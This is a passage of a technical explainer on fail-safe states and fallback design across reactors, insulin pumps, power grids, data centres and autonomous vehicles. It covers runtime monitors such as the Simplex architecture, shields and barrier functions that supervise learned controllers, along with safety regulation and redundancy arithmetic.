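| 1 week | 0.25% | 8 MW | 11 tonnes |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 4 MW | 6 tonnes |

The last column assumes that the water starts at 20°C. More detailed methods estimate somewhat more heat in the first day. The heat falls quickly at first and then very slowly, so a reactor needs cooling for weeks after it shuts down.

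At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the three running reactors shut down correctly when an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 emergency generators. The owner's analysis suggests that fuel damage in the first reactor began about four hours after the earthquake. The other two reactors kept some cooling for longer, but their fuel melted over the next three days. All three reactors passed the first two tests but failed the third because of the same tsunami.

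Other sectors' fallbacks can also put reactors under strain. When the Spanish grid collapsed in 2025, the four reactors then running shut down and lost the outside supply that normally powers their cooling. Diesel generators powered the cooling until the grid returned. Some newer designs can do without generators for a time. The American AP1000, for example, can cool itself for 72 hours using gravity and natural circulation.

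Nuclear operators have been cautious with machine-learning software. They use it mainly to help staff search documents and predict equipment faults, and neither use involves controlling a reactor. Diablo Canyon in California, for example, began installing a document search tool in 2024.

### Insulin pumps

Whether a medical device can safely stop depends on what it delivers. Intensive care patients may need a noradrenaline pump to maintain their blood pressure. An interruption can quickly become dangerous because the body removes half of the drug in about two minutes, whereas insulin lasts for hours.

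People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin. An automated pump gives them a small continuous dose and adjusts it using a glucose sensor under the skin. Too much insulin can make a person unconscious within hours or less. Too little lets glucose and acids called ketones build up, which can lead to life-threatening ketoacidosis, often within about four to ten hours. Suspending the pump therefore reduces the risk of an insulin overdose but creates a risk of ketoacidosis, which develops more slowly.

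A rough calculation shows why the suspension has to end:

eventual rise in glucose = dose per hour × hours suspended × fall in glucose per unit

If someone needs 0.8 units of insulin an hour and each unit lowers their glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, missing two hours raises their glucose by about 4 mmol/L, for example from a low 4 to a moderately high 8. Missing six hours raises it by 12, to a level at which many patients are told to check for ketones.

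If the user does not respond to an automatic suspension, Medtronic's insulin pumps resume the continuous dose after two hours. A trial published in 2013 tested an early version with 247 people over three months. Those whose pumps could suspend the dose had about 32 per cent fewer episodes of low glucose at night, and nobody developed ketoacidosis.

Detection is the weaker point. Sleeping on the sensor can cause a false low reading and an unnecessary suspension of insulin. When a tube is blocked, the pump still registers insulin as delivered, and at a low dose it may take hours to detect the blockage. If the sensor signal is lost, many systems return to a preset dose, as a traffic signal returns to a stored plan.

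One patient's suspended pump puts no extra load on other patients' pumps, so these fallbacks do not cascade as generator trips do. But many pumps can still fail from the same cause. In early 2024, a fault in an iPhone app made it crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the batteries of Tandem insulin pumps connected to it. By mid-April, the US regulator knew of 224 injuries and no deaths. Each patient needed another source of insulin, but not all at the same moment or from the same place.

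Automated pumps usually change the dose every few minutes without the user's approval. Most of their algorithms are written formulas, although some adjust themselves to the user's readings. Researchers at the University of Virginia have trained a neural network to imitate an existing dosing algorithm. In a short supervised trial published in 2024, the network kept participants' glucose in the target range 86 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the original.

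### How the fallbacks compare

The times below are rough and assume that whatever the fallback depends on, such as cooling or backup computers, is missing or has run out. For air traffic control, the limit is how long staff can keep flight data accurate without restricting departures.

| Sector | Fallback | Time before harm | When many units fall back together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in flight | Backup computers, then simpler controls | Under a second to minutes | No safe shared stop in the air; grounding a fleet cancels flights |
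| Electric power | Generators disconnect, then some customers | Seconds | The remaining generators may disconnect too, causing a blackout |
| Chemical reactor | Stop the reaction and keep cooling | Minutes to hours | Units may compete for, or lose, the same cooling and power |
| Air traffic control | Restrict departures | About two hours | Passengers are stranded, but aircraft stay apart |
| Nuclear reactor | Insert control rods and keep cooling | Hours | The grid loses power, and every reactor needs backup cooling |
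| Insulin pump | Suspend briefly, then return to a preset dose | About four to ten hours | Many patients need other insulin, but one pump does not affect another |

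## How can a learned controller be given a safe state?

Engineers design a relay so that nearly all its failures end in a stop. They cannot do this with a trained neural network, because nobody can list in advance everything it might do. Instead, they can pair the network with a simpler, verified controller and add a monitor that switches to that controller while it can still keep the system safe.

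### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out this approach in a 2001 paper called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The Simplex architecture has three parts:

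- a main controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified
- a backup controller, which is verified but may perform less well
- a monitor, which checks the main controller's commands and decides which controller is in charge.

Sha illustrates the idea with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A computer can run a fast, unverified sorting program, check that the resulting list is in order, and use a slow but proven program if the list is wrong or late. Control is harder because often nobody can tell whether a command is correct. Sha's monitor therefore checks only whether the backup could still take over safely after the command, and if so, it allows even a poor command.

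The states from which the backup can still keep the system safe form the recoverable set. A state is everything relevant about the system at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give a definition that, in simplified notation, says a state x is recoverable if

h(x_b(t)) ≥ 0 for every time t from 0 to T, and x_b(T) is in B

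Here x_b(t) is the state t seconds after the backup takes over, and h is the safety margin, which becomes negative when the system breaks a limit. B is a set of states in which the backup can keep the system indefinitely. The backup must be able to bring the system into B within T seconds without breaking a limit on the way. For a car approaching an obstacle, h could be the remaining gap and B the set of states in which the car is stationary.

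If R is the recoverable set and u is the main controller's command, the switching rule is

use u if the state after u is in R; otherwise use the backup's command

A system that starts in R stays there because the monitor allows only commands that lead to another recoverable state. The backup can keep the system safe starting from any of these states. This guarantee assumes that the monitor predicts the next state correctly.

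The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, although neither of its controllers is learned. Its normal flight control software is complex, and its secondary software uses control laws from the older 747. Sha explains that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise. Automatic train protection and the monitor in a traffic signal cabinet also fit this pattern. In train protection, the driver is the unverified controller and the brakes are the backup.

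Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the main controller cannot corrupt the backup, that the backup runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the designers have assumed could happen. The British flight-planning system would have failed the third check because its backup ran the same software as the main computer.

The monitor may also switch back when the system is safe and stable again, according to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025).

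### The last moment to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup controller can only brake, at 5 m/s². Once the brakes act, the car needs

20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. If they take half a second to act, it covers another 10 metres first, so at this speed a state is recoverable only if the obstacle is at least 50 metres away.

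The monitor has to switch slightly earlier than that. If it checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor can let it hold its speed only if the obstacle is at least 52 metres away. If the main controller wants to accelerate at 3 m/s², the car will be going slightly faster at the next check and will need 51.4 metres to stop, so the monitor can allow that command only if the obstacle is at least 53.4 metres away.

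| Distance to obstacle | Command to hold speed | Command to accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| 54 m | Allowed | Allowed |
| 53 m | Allowed | Rejected |
| 51 m | Rejected | Rejected |

If the car first detects the obstacle at 100 metres and holds its speed, the main controller has 2.4 seconds to react before the monitor must apply the brakes.

These limits work only if the car can brake as hard as assumed. On a wet road where it can brake at only 3 m/s², a car that switches at 50 metres will hit the obstacle at about 46 km/h. The Talerddig collision involved the same mistaken assumption about grip. Designers could assume 3 m/s² everywhere, but the monitor would then intervene at almost 80 metres even on a dry road.

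The recoverable set can be calculated with one line of algebra for a car on a straight road, but it may be very hard to calculate for a machine with many moving parts. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reviews two ways to handle this. Designers can work out simple conditions in advance that the monitor can check quickly, though these may be too restrictive. Or the monitor can test the proposed commands while the machine is running and use a stored safe plan if the test takes too long. With either method, if the recoverable set is poorly known, the main controller has less freedom than it could safely have.

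### Shields and barrier functions

Shielding can limit a learned controller without handing over control completely. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards. A shield restricts the actions the controller may take, both during and after training.

A shield depends on a set of safe states, W. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) counts a state as safe if the controller has some strategy that avoids harm forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then follows this rule:

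allow action a in state s only if every state that could follow is in W

For example, suppose a tank has a capacity of 100 litres. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. In the worst case, nobody draws any water and the tank gains 6 litres. The shield therefore lets the controller open the valve only if the tank contains 94 litres or less.

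*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two versions of a shield. One gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. The other lets the learner choose any action and replaces that action only if it is unsafe.

Both need a model of how the environment can respond, and nobody has a complete one for a city street. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates this model automatically for small grid worlds, such as a slippery floor beside lava, and computes the shield once before training. On a slippery floor, every useful action may carry some risk, so the user sets how much risk the shield tolerates.

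A control barrier function suits quantities that change continuously, such as speed and distance. It is a safety margin h for which, in every permitted state, at least one available command satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but more slowly as less of it remains, and at zero it may not shrink at all. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes applications that include car safety systems and a robot walking on stepping stones. Typically, a filter picks the permitted command closest to the one that the main controller wanted.

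For the car in the braking example, ignoring the delay in the brakes, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop. With α at 0.5 per second, a car at 20 m/s has these limits:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | Acceleration of up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | Holding speed, but no acceleration |
| 60 m | 20 m | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
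| 40 m | 0 m | Braking at the full 5 m/s² |

The Simplex monitor would not intervene until the last moment, and then it would brake fully. The barrier function slows the car gradually, which is more comfortable for passengers and gives drivers behind more warning, but it starts to restrict the main controller much earlier.

Singletary and colleagues tested a variant of this method on a modified F-16 fighter. The backup manoeuvre returned it to a condition such as level flight. As the aircraft approached a limit, the system mixed the pilot's commands with those of the backup:

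command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

Here λ rises from 0, when the pilot has full control, to 1, when the backup does. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a pilot flew the aircraft under limits on altitude, acceleration and the area it could enter, and in some tests tried to break them. Singletary and colleagues report that the system enforced the limits every time.

The method can also supervise a learned controller, but in these flights it supervised a human. Fourteen scenarios are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if they had been a random sample, no failures would be consistent with a true rate of almost one in five. The mathematical proof is a stronger argument for safety, but it holds only if the model of the aircraft is accurate.

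### Google's data-centre cooling

Google has used a similar arrangement in its data centres, where learned software took direct control of the cooling in the late 2010s. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the software read thousands of sensors every five minutes and used neural networks to predict how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. It then chose the actions that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints.

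The actions had to pass two checks before they took effect. The first compared them with a list of constraints that the data-centre operators had written. In the second, the data centre's local control system applied its own constraints. The software also discarded low-confidence actions.

If the software violated a constraint, the system automatically and gradually moved to a neutral state. Operators could also switch the software off at any time, and conventional rules would take over. Because the cooling keeps running, this fallback is fail-operational, or at worst a degraded mode that uses more energy.

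Google also kept the software within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. A site that lost a 30 per cent saving by returning to the old rules would need about 43 per cent more energy for cooling. Many sites could return to the old rules at the same time without endangering anyone, though they would use more electricity.

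Gamble and Gao's account, now more than eight years old, describes how the safeguards should work, but not how often the system had fallen back or how well the safeguards worked. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes Google's cooling software in the present tense, but links it to a 40 per cent saving from a programme that began in 2016, when the software only made recommendations. Google probably still uses learned software for cooling, but the magazine's description is weak evidence of how much control the software has today.

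A learned controller is easier to give a safe state in cooling than in driving. Temperatures usually change slowly enough for a five-minute cycle, and thermometers measure the danger directly, whereas a self-driving car has to infer from images and laser readings whether anything is in its way.

### When the monitor shares the mistake

In the braking example, the monitor needs the distance to the obstacle. If this comes from the same learned perception that the main controller uses, and that perception misses the obstacle, the monitor will approve every command until the car crashes, even if the recoverable set is correct. Similarly, in the Cruise accident, the car moved again because it had misclassified the collision.

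One answer is to give the monitor its own, simpler perception. A design called Perception Simplex uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a geometric algorithm with no learned parts. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain that this algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle if

height of obstacle ≥ k × distance + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. The guarantee also limits the car's speed. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.1 metres, the monitor could be sure of detecting a box 40 centimetres high only within 30 metres. With the brakes in the earlier example, the car could then go no faster than 54 km/h and still be sure of stopping in time.

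The simple detector does not detect lanes, so it may also stop the car for an obstacle beside its path. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the monitor use one learned output, the position of the lane markings. The monitor brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in the next lane, and ignores those further away.

They tested this in a driving simulator without other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned driver's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each arrangement had ten runs with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten with it in a neighbouring lane:

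| Arrangement | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in neighbouring lane | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 seconds |
| With simple detector | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 seconds |
| With simple detector and lane markings | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 seconds |

The simple detector prevented every collision with the obstacle in the neighbouring lane, but it also stopped the car unnecessarily in nine runs out of ten. Using the lane markings reduced unnecessary stops to three runs in ten, although completed trips still took about 44 per cent longer than with the learned driver alone.

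When the obstacle was in the car's lane, neither protected car finished its route, because the researchers ended each run once the car had stopped. In a separate simulator, the monitor sent the obstacle's location to the planning software so that it could try to plan a way around. The car then completed 29 of 39 runs.

These results come from a few simple scenarios. The guarantee relies on the strong assumptions that obstacles do not move towards the car, the sensors work, and the brakes respond. It does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem, but note that the method suits motorways that separate opposing traffic.

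Letting the monitor use lane markings also makes it depend partly on the learned software again. If that software puts a lane line in the wrong place, the monitor may ignore an obstacle straight ahead. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is already unsafe, since it could drift into oncoming traffic. They also prove that the monitor still protects against a missed obstacle as long as lane detection works.

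They accept that the risk is higher if both fail, but call the increase marginal. It depends on three probabilities: f₁, that a lane error causes a failure directly; f₂, that a missed obstacle does so without a monitor; and f₃, that a lane error misleads the monitor. With both faults present, the chance of a failure is:

| Arrangement | Chance of failure | If f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
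| Learned driver alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 92% |
| With simple detector | f₁ | 20% |
| With simple detector and lane markings | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 56% |

With these invented figures, the increase from 20 to 56 per cent is large. The increase matters less if the two faults rarely occur together, but they may have a common cause. Bansal and colleagues call lane and obstacle detection independent because neither uses the other's output. However, in their test system one network performs both tasks with the same sensors, so glare or a dirty camera could affect both.

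Another proposal is to have the network estimate its own uncertainty, as Google's cooling software does, and to use the backup when confidence is low. This can catch some errors, but not those the network makes with high confidence. Researchers have also tried to prove mathematically that a network will behave correctly, but according to Bansal and colleagues, these proofs take too much computation for the large networks in modern self-driving cars.

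A separate detector is the strongest of these answers because engineers can state exactly which obstacles it will detect. Its drawback is the number of unnecessary stops it causes.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A backup controller is therefore an optional way to comply. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75* page, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation.

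The rule on human oversight comes closer to requiring a safe state. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says that the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". Coming to a halt suits a factory robot better than an aircraft or a chemical reactor.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in Article 15. It also does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late:

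| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including safety components in road traffic management and electricity supply | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, and such products themselves | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to AI in trains, cars or aircraft. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that most of the Act's duties do not apply to products covered by certain sector laws, including those on rail, vehicles, aviation and, since July 2026, machinery. For aviation, the amending regulation requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. Any duty to provide a fallback will therefore depend on each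 sector's own rules.

The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. According to the regulation's explanatory text, software intended only to optimise performance has no safety function. But the definition still covers any component whose failure endangers people or property. Software that only shortens queues at traffic lights might therefore still count as a safety component unless an independent monitor prevents conflicting green signals.

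More specific advice is available in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency published in December 2025 with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, dams and traffic lights. The guidance is voluntary. It recommends that operators of critical infrastructure:

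- have a mechanism that returns any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control
- set thresholds for making that change, for example when the AI's performance becomes too poor
- plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system without disrupting critical operations
- limit how far AI controls equipment without a person involved.

CISA adds that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. It does not set numerical thresholds, because what counts as safe differs between sectors.

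The agencies also identify two weaknesses in relying on people as the fallback. Staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand, and when AI directly controls equipment, a problem can grow before anyone notices it. They warn that AI can increase the risk of a cascade by coupling actions more tightly. The advice is for individual operators, but a faulty update from a shared supplier could return many plants to manual control on the same day.

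## Can safe stops be made rarer or more local without losing safety?

A more sensitive trigger catches more hazards but also causes more needless stops. To reduce both missed hazards and needless stops, engineers need better information about the fault or a milder response than a full stop.

The Californian utility PG&E faces this trade-off with its power lines. When the fire risk is high, it switches them to settings that cut the current faster after a fault, so that a branch touching a wire is less likely to start a fire. Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2025) gives PG&E's own estimate that the settings reduced ignitions in high-risk weather by 65 per cent in 2024 compared with 2018–2020. From January to July 2024, lines with these settings had 1,108 outages and 22 reportable fires. If the 65 per cent applied to all of those lines, the settings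 prevented about 41 fires, or one for every 27 outages.

The number of extra outages per fire prevented is probably lower, because some of these faults would have cut the power under ordinary settings too. PG&E found no cause for 39 per cent of the outages. It suspects that a bird or branch often touched the line and fell away, so nobody can say which of those outages were unnecessary.

### Two channels or three

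Extra sensors can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose each channel, meaning a sensor and its electronics, misses a real hazard with probability p and asks for a stop when there is no hazard with probability q. If the channels fail independently and the system stops when either of two channels asks, then

missed hazards = p², false stops ≈ 2q

If the system has three channels and stops when at least two ask, two channels must be wrong together to cause either error. Three channels make three possible pairs, so

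missed hazards ≈ 3p², false stops ≈ 3q²

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's errors have a cause that affects every channel at once, such as ice on all the sensors or the same mistake in calibrating them. With p and q both 0.001, the results per million hazards, and per million checks when there is no hazard, are:

| The system stops when | Missed, independent | False stops, independent | Missed, 5% shared | False stops, 5% shared |
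|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its only channel asks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two asks | 1 | 2,000 | 51 | 1,950 |
| Two of three ask | 3 | 3 | 53 | 53 |

Two-out-of-three voting is still much better than a single channel, but shared causes now account for about 95 per cent of its errors, so adding a fourth or fifth identical channel would hardly help.

Five per cent may be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest assuming that shared causes produce 11 to 20 per cent of undetected dangerous failures, depending on the equipment, up from 5 to 7 per cent in the industry's handbook. At 12 per cent, both voting arrangements in the table would miss about 120 hazards in a million. The installations varied widely. The data also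 concern missed hazards, so the share for false stops may differ.

Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, derives the equivalent result for false stops over time. For two-out-of-three voting,

false stops per year = 6 × (1 − β)² × λ² × repair time + β × λ

where λ is the number of false alarms per channel per year, β is the shared fraction, and the repair time is in years. Take a channel that gives one false alarm in ten years and needs a day to repair, with β at 5 per cent. Independent coincidences then cause a false stop about once in 6,700 years, and shared causes about once in 200. Ye notes that engineers can usually ignore the first term.

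### A thousand cars and one trigger

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 robotaxis, and each makes a false stop once in 1,000 days on average. The company then has to deal with an average of one false stop a day. If the stops are independent, ten or more will fall on the same day about once in 25,000 years.

If 5 per cent of each car's false stops instead come from a shared trigger that stops all 1,000 cars, the average number of stops stays the same, but all the cars stop together about once in 55 years. The chance of this happening on a given day is the chance of the shared trigger that day. Multiplying the cars' individual chances of stopping gives a meaningless answer because these stops are not independent.

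Low frequency on the grid triggered the stops that stranded British trains in August 2019. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee counted only one earlier loss of generation on that scale in 25 years. Two such events in 25 years is about one day in 4,600, whether the fleet has 29 trains or 290.

Data centres have the same problem on a larger scale. When the grid voltage sags, they can protect their computers by switching to their own batteries and generators. But a single fault can cause a sag across a wide area, and the firm Kenteel Engineering, cited by Utility Dive, warns that many sites may then drop off the grid together. *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) reports that after a fault on a Virginia transmission line in July 2024, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand at 60 connection points.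 On 22 July 2026, Northern Virginia lost 3.8 GW. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that this was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator.

### Five remedies and the hazards they readmit

Engineers have several ways to make stops rarer, shorter or more local. Each gives up some of the protection that a full stop provides.

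| Remedy | Main benefit | Hazard it readmits |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded modes | Some service continues | Slow collisions and human mistakes |
| Continuing to a station or lay-by | People can get out safely, and the route stays clear | A faulty vehicle keeps moving |
| Automatic reset | Nobody has to wait for staff | Power may return to damaged equipment |
| Ride-through | Brief disturbances cause no stop | Equipment stays connected to a faulty supply |
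| Diverse equipment and staged updates | Only part of the fleet stops | Old faults remain for longer, and each extra design has faults of its own |

In a degraded mode, a train running on sight at 40 km/h has one-sixteenth of the energy it has at 160 km/h, so a collision would do far less damage. But it delays the trains behind and relies more on people. This is worthwhile for a few kilometres around a failed track circuit, but running a whole network this way for a whole day gives tired staff many more chances to make a mistake.

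Power companies can also shrink the area that a stop affects. PG&E had installed 450 extra devices by July 2025 to divide its lines into shorter segments. The average outage on lines with the fast settings affected 780 customers in the first seven months of 2025, only 12 per cent fewer than the 884 in the same months of 2022. Outages also became shorter.

**Continuing to a safer place.** The tunnel fires showed why a burning train should usually keep going until it is outside. More generally, a vehicle should continue if

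risk per minute moving × minutes to refuge < risk per minute standing × minutes stranded

If a station is five minutes away and passengers would otherwise wait 90 minutes on the track, continuing is safer as long as a minute of moving is less than 18 times as dangerous as a minute of standing. Engineers rarely have good figures for either risk, but they can still use the rule to sort faults in advance. A lost radio link barely affects the risk of moving, whereas a brake fault or a possible pedestrian under the car raises it so much that the vehicle should stop at once.

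Like a car that pulls over, a train that leaves a tunnel before stopping needs more equipment to keep working despite the fault than one that stops immediately. It needs traction power and fire-resistant cables.

The Office of Rail and Road judged that the trains that stopped in August 2019 could probably have restarted automatically without added risk once the frequency was normal again. The low frequency originated outside the train, the train could measure it, and the danger of interference ended when the frequency recovered. The original design also restarted the converters at a slightly higher frequency than the one that stopped them. Without this gap, a frequency hovering around the limit could switch them on and off repeatedly.

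A reset is much riskier when the fault may still be there. If a branch is lying on a power line, restoring the current can start the fire that the stop prevented, so PG&E's crews patrol a line before switching it back on. Filsinger Energy Partners noted that staff under pressure to restore power might shorten these patrols. They examined about 20 of the fastest restorations and found that all appeared to follow the rules.

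**Ride-through.** ERCOT's *Trending Topic Ride Through* (2026), from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes ride-through as staying connected during brief, normal disturbances of voltage or frequency. Texas had recorded more than 25 incidents in which 100 to 450 MW of computing demand disappeared. In July 2026 its utility commission approved a rule, set out in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), that requires new large computing sites to stay connected for these minimum times:

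| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| 110–120% | 1 second |
| 90–110% | No limit |
| 80–90% | 2 seconds |
| 50–80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35–50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

During a deeper sag, a site may draw less power, but it must return to at least 90 per cent of its earlier demand within two seconds after the voltage recovers. The rule also bars sites from tripping on a single instantaneous frequency reading.

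When the grid's frequency falls, sites must stay connected indefinitely down to 58.8 Hz, and for 299 seconds down to 57.5 Hz. The American grid runs at 60 Hz, so 58.8 Hz is 2 per cent below normal, as was the 49 Hz at which the British trains shut down. An equivalent rule would have required those trains to keep running throughout the disturbance.

Opponents doubted that suitable equipment was available and that ERCOT had the authority to impose such rules on electricity customers. Some wanted "guidance" instead of requirements. Sites running by 14 November 2025 are exempt unless they make certain changes. Many sites with contracts signed by then are also exempt, so the older sites can continue to trip. A site that fails to ride through has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to write a plan and normally 180 to carry it out. ERCOT can disconnect it sooner if it poses an imminent risk.

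One power company wanted a stricter rule requiring sites to recover within two seconds, even after disturbances so severe that they were allowed to disconnect. The grid operator, ERCOT, declined in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026) because sites might then choose to disconnect instead of trying to ride through.

Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that draft national standards cover computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, and PJM each submitted proposals to the federal regulator in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

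Letting generators ride through a disturbance brings back a danger to people, because a small generator may keep a local line live after it separates from the rest of the grid, while crews believe the line is dead. Britain still made its generators' protection against rapid frequency changes less sensitive, first for generators above 5 MW and then, from 2019, for smaller ones. The change was far from complete in August 2019, when many small generators still disconnected.

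**Diverse equipment and staged updates.** If two halves of a fleet run different software, a fault in one version stops only half the vehicles. Mass stops may happen twice as often, since each version has its own faults, but the queues for help are shorter. Total waiting time grows roughly with the square of the number of vehicles stopped, so two stops of 500 cars cause about half as much waiting as one stop of 1,000. The company must pay to develop, test and maintain both versions.

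A cheaper option is to update cars in stages. If a company first updates 50 of its 1,000 cars and the new version has an obvious fault, only those 50 will stop. But a trial is unlikely to reveal a fault that only a rare event triggers. Severe frequency drops happened twice in 25 years, so a three-month trial would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including one.

Delaying a software update also carries risk. The manufacturer of the Hornsea wind farm's equipment had already prepared an update that would have prevented the farm's failure on 9 August 2019. Installation was due on 14 August, but engineers brought it forward to 10 August, the day after the blackout.

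Replacing hardware takes longer. In December 2024, a supplier told PG&E that a faulty part in some controllers could make switches on its power lines open and close without a command. PG&E had about 2,600 of these controllers. It started with the riskiest and had replaced about 2,200 by mid-September 2025, including all those it considered important for its fast-trip settings.

### Planning the restart

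On 9 August 2019, an oil refinery shut down safely when the grid frequency fell, but took several weeks to resume full operation. Recovery can be the longest part of a disruption, and designers may leave it unplanned if they consider only how a system stops.

Each kind of stop needs a rule for who may reset it: the machine itself, the driver, remote staff or a visiting technician. The rule should consider whether a reset could make the fault worse, which was Siemens's reason for requiring technicians, and how many units the same condition could stop at once. If the condition could stop the whole fleet, requiring a visit for each reset needs a very good justification.

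The number of staff follows from the reset rules:

staff needed = units stopped × minutes per reset ÷ longest acceptable wait in minutes

If 300 cars stop and each needs a 20-minute visit, the company needs 100 people on the road to clear them all within an hour. If remote staff can safely clear 270 of the cars in two minutes each, it needs only nine remote staff and ten people on the road. Waymo's changes after the San Francisco blackout went further by eliminating many of the cars' requests for remote help.

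The order in which failed trains are released also affects the total delay. Suppose a technician needs 30 minutes to release each of two failed trains, and one of them is blocking five working trains. Starting with the blocking train causes 240 minutes of total delay (six trains wait 30 minutes and one waits 60). Starting with the other train causes 390 minutes.

Releasing everything at once can also cause a second failure. *Large Load Risk*, from Texas RE, which monitors grid reliability in Texas, warns that large sites must manage their return to the grid so that demand does not rise too quickly. Apollo Go's staged return to Wuhan inconvenienced customers. FintecDaily found that passengers in one district could complete trips while those in another waited a long time without getting a car. But with a staged return, any remaining fault affects fewer cars.

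Finally, staff need to practise. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee found that ineffective continuity plans had made the 2019 disruption worse. One airport switched to backup power and had its normal supply back within a few minutes, but a fault in its internal network disrupted services such as check-in for about 50 minutes. A drill that switches the supply can reveal this kind of fault, which a tabletop discussion would probably miss. Such a drill can also cause an outage, so it is best run during a quiet period with staff standing by.

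### If in doubt, stop?

Engineers who favor stopping whenever there is doubt can argue that delays, unlike deaths, are temporary. A simple rule is also easier to check and protects staff from pressure to keep to the timetable. If controllers are allowed to weigh the disruption from each stop, they may gradually talk themselves into ignoring warnings.

Those who count availability as part of safety reply that needless stops injure people too. Ye argues that operators may bypass the protection if frequent false trips undermine their trust in it, and that every restart is another opportunity for human error. The collision at Elstow began with a false alarm. A functional safety standard for the process industry already requires designers to set a maximum rate of false trips, but Ye says safety engineers often overlook this requirement.

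The same argument applies to PG&E. The average customer's time without power nearly tripled between 2015 and 2024, partly because of the fast-trip settings and planned shutoffs. When California's regulator, Energy Safety (2024), approved the company's wildfire plan, it told PG&E to better evaluate how the settings affect safety. PG&E also gives batteries to some customers who have repeated outages, which reduces the harm without making the lines more likely to start fires.

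A rough calculation can settle some of these disputes. Stopping is worthwhile if

chance that the hazard is real × deaths prevented > deaths caused by the stop

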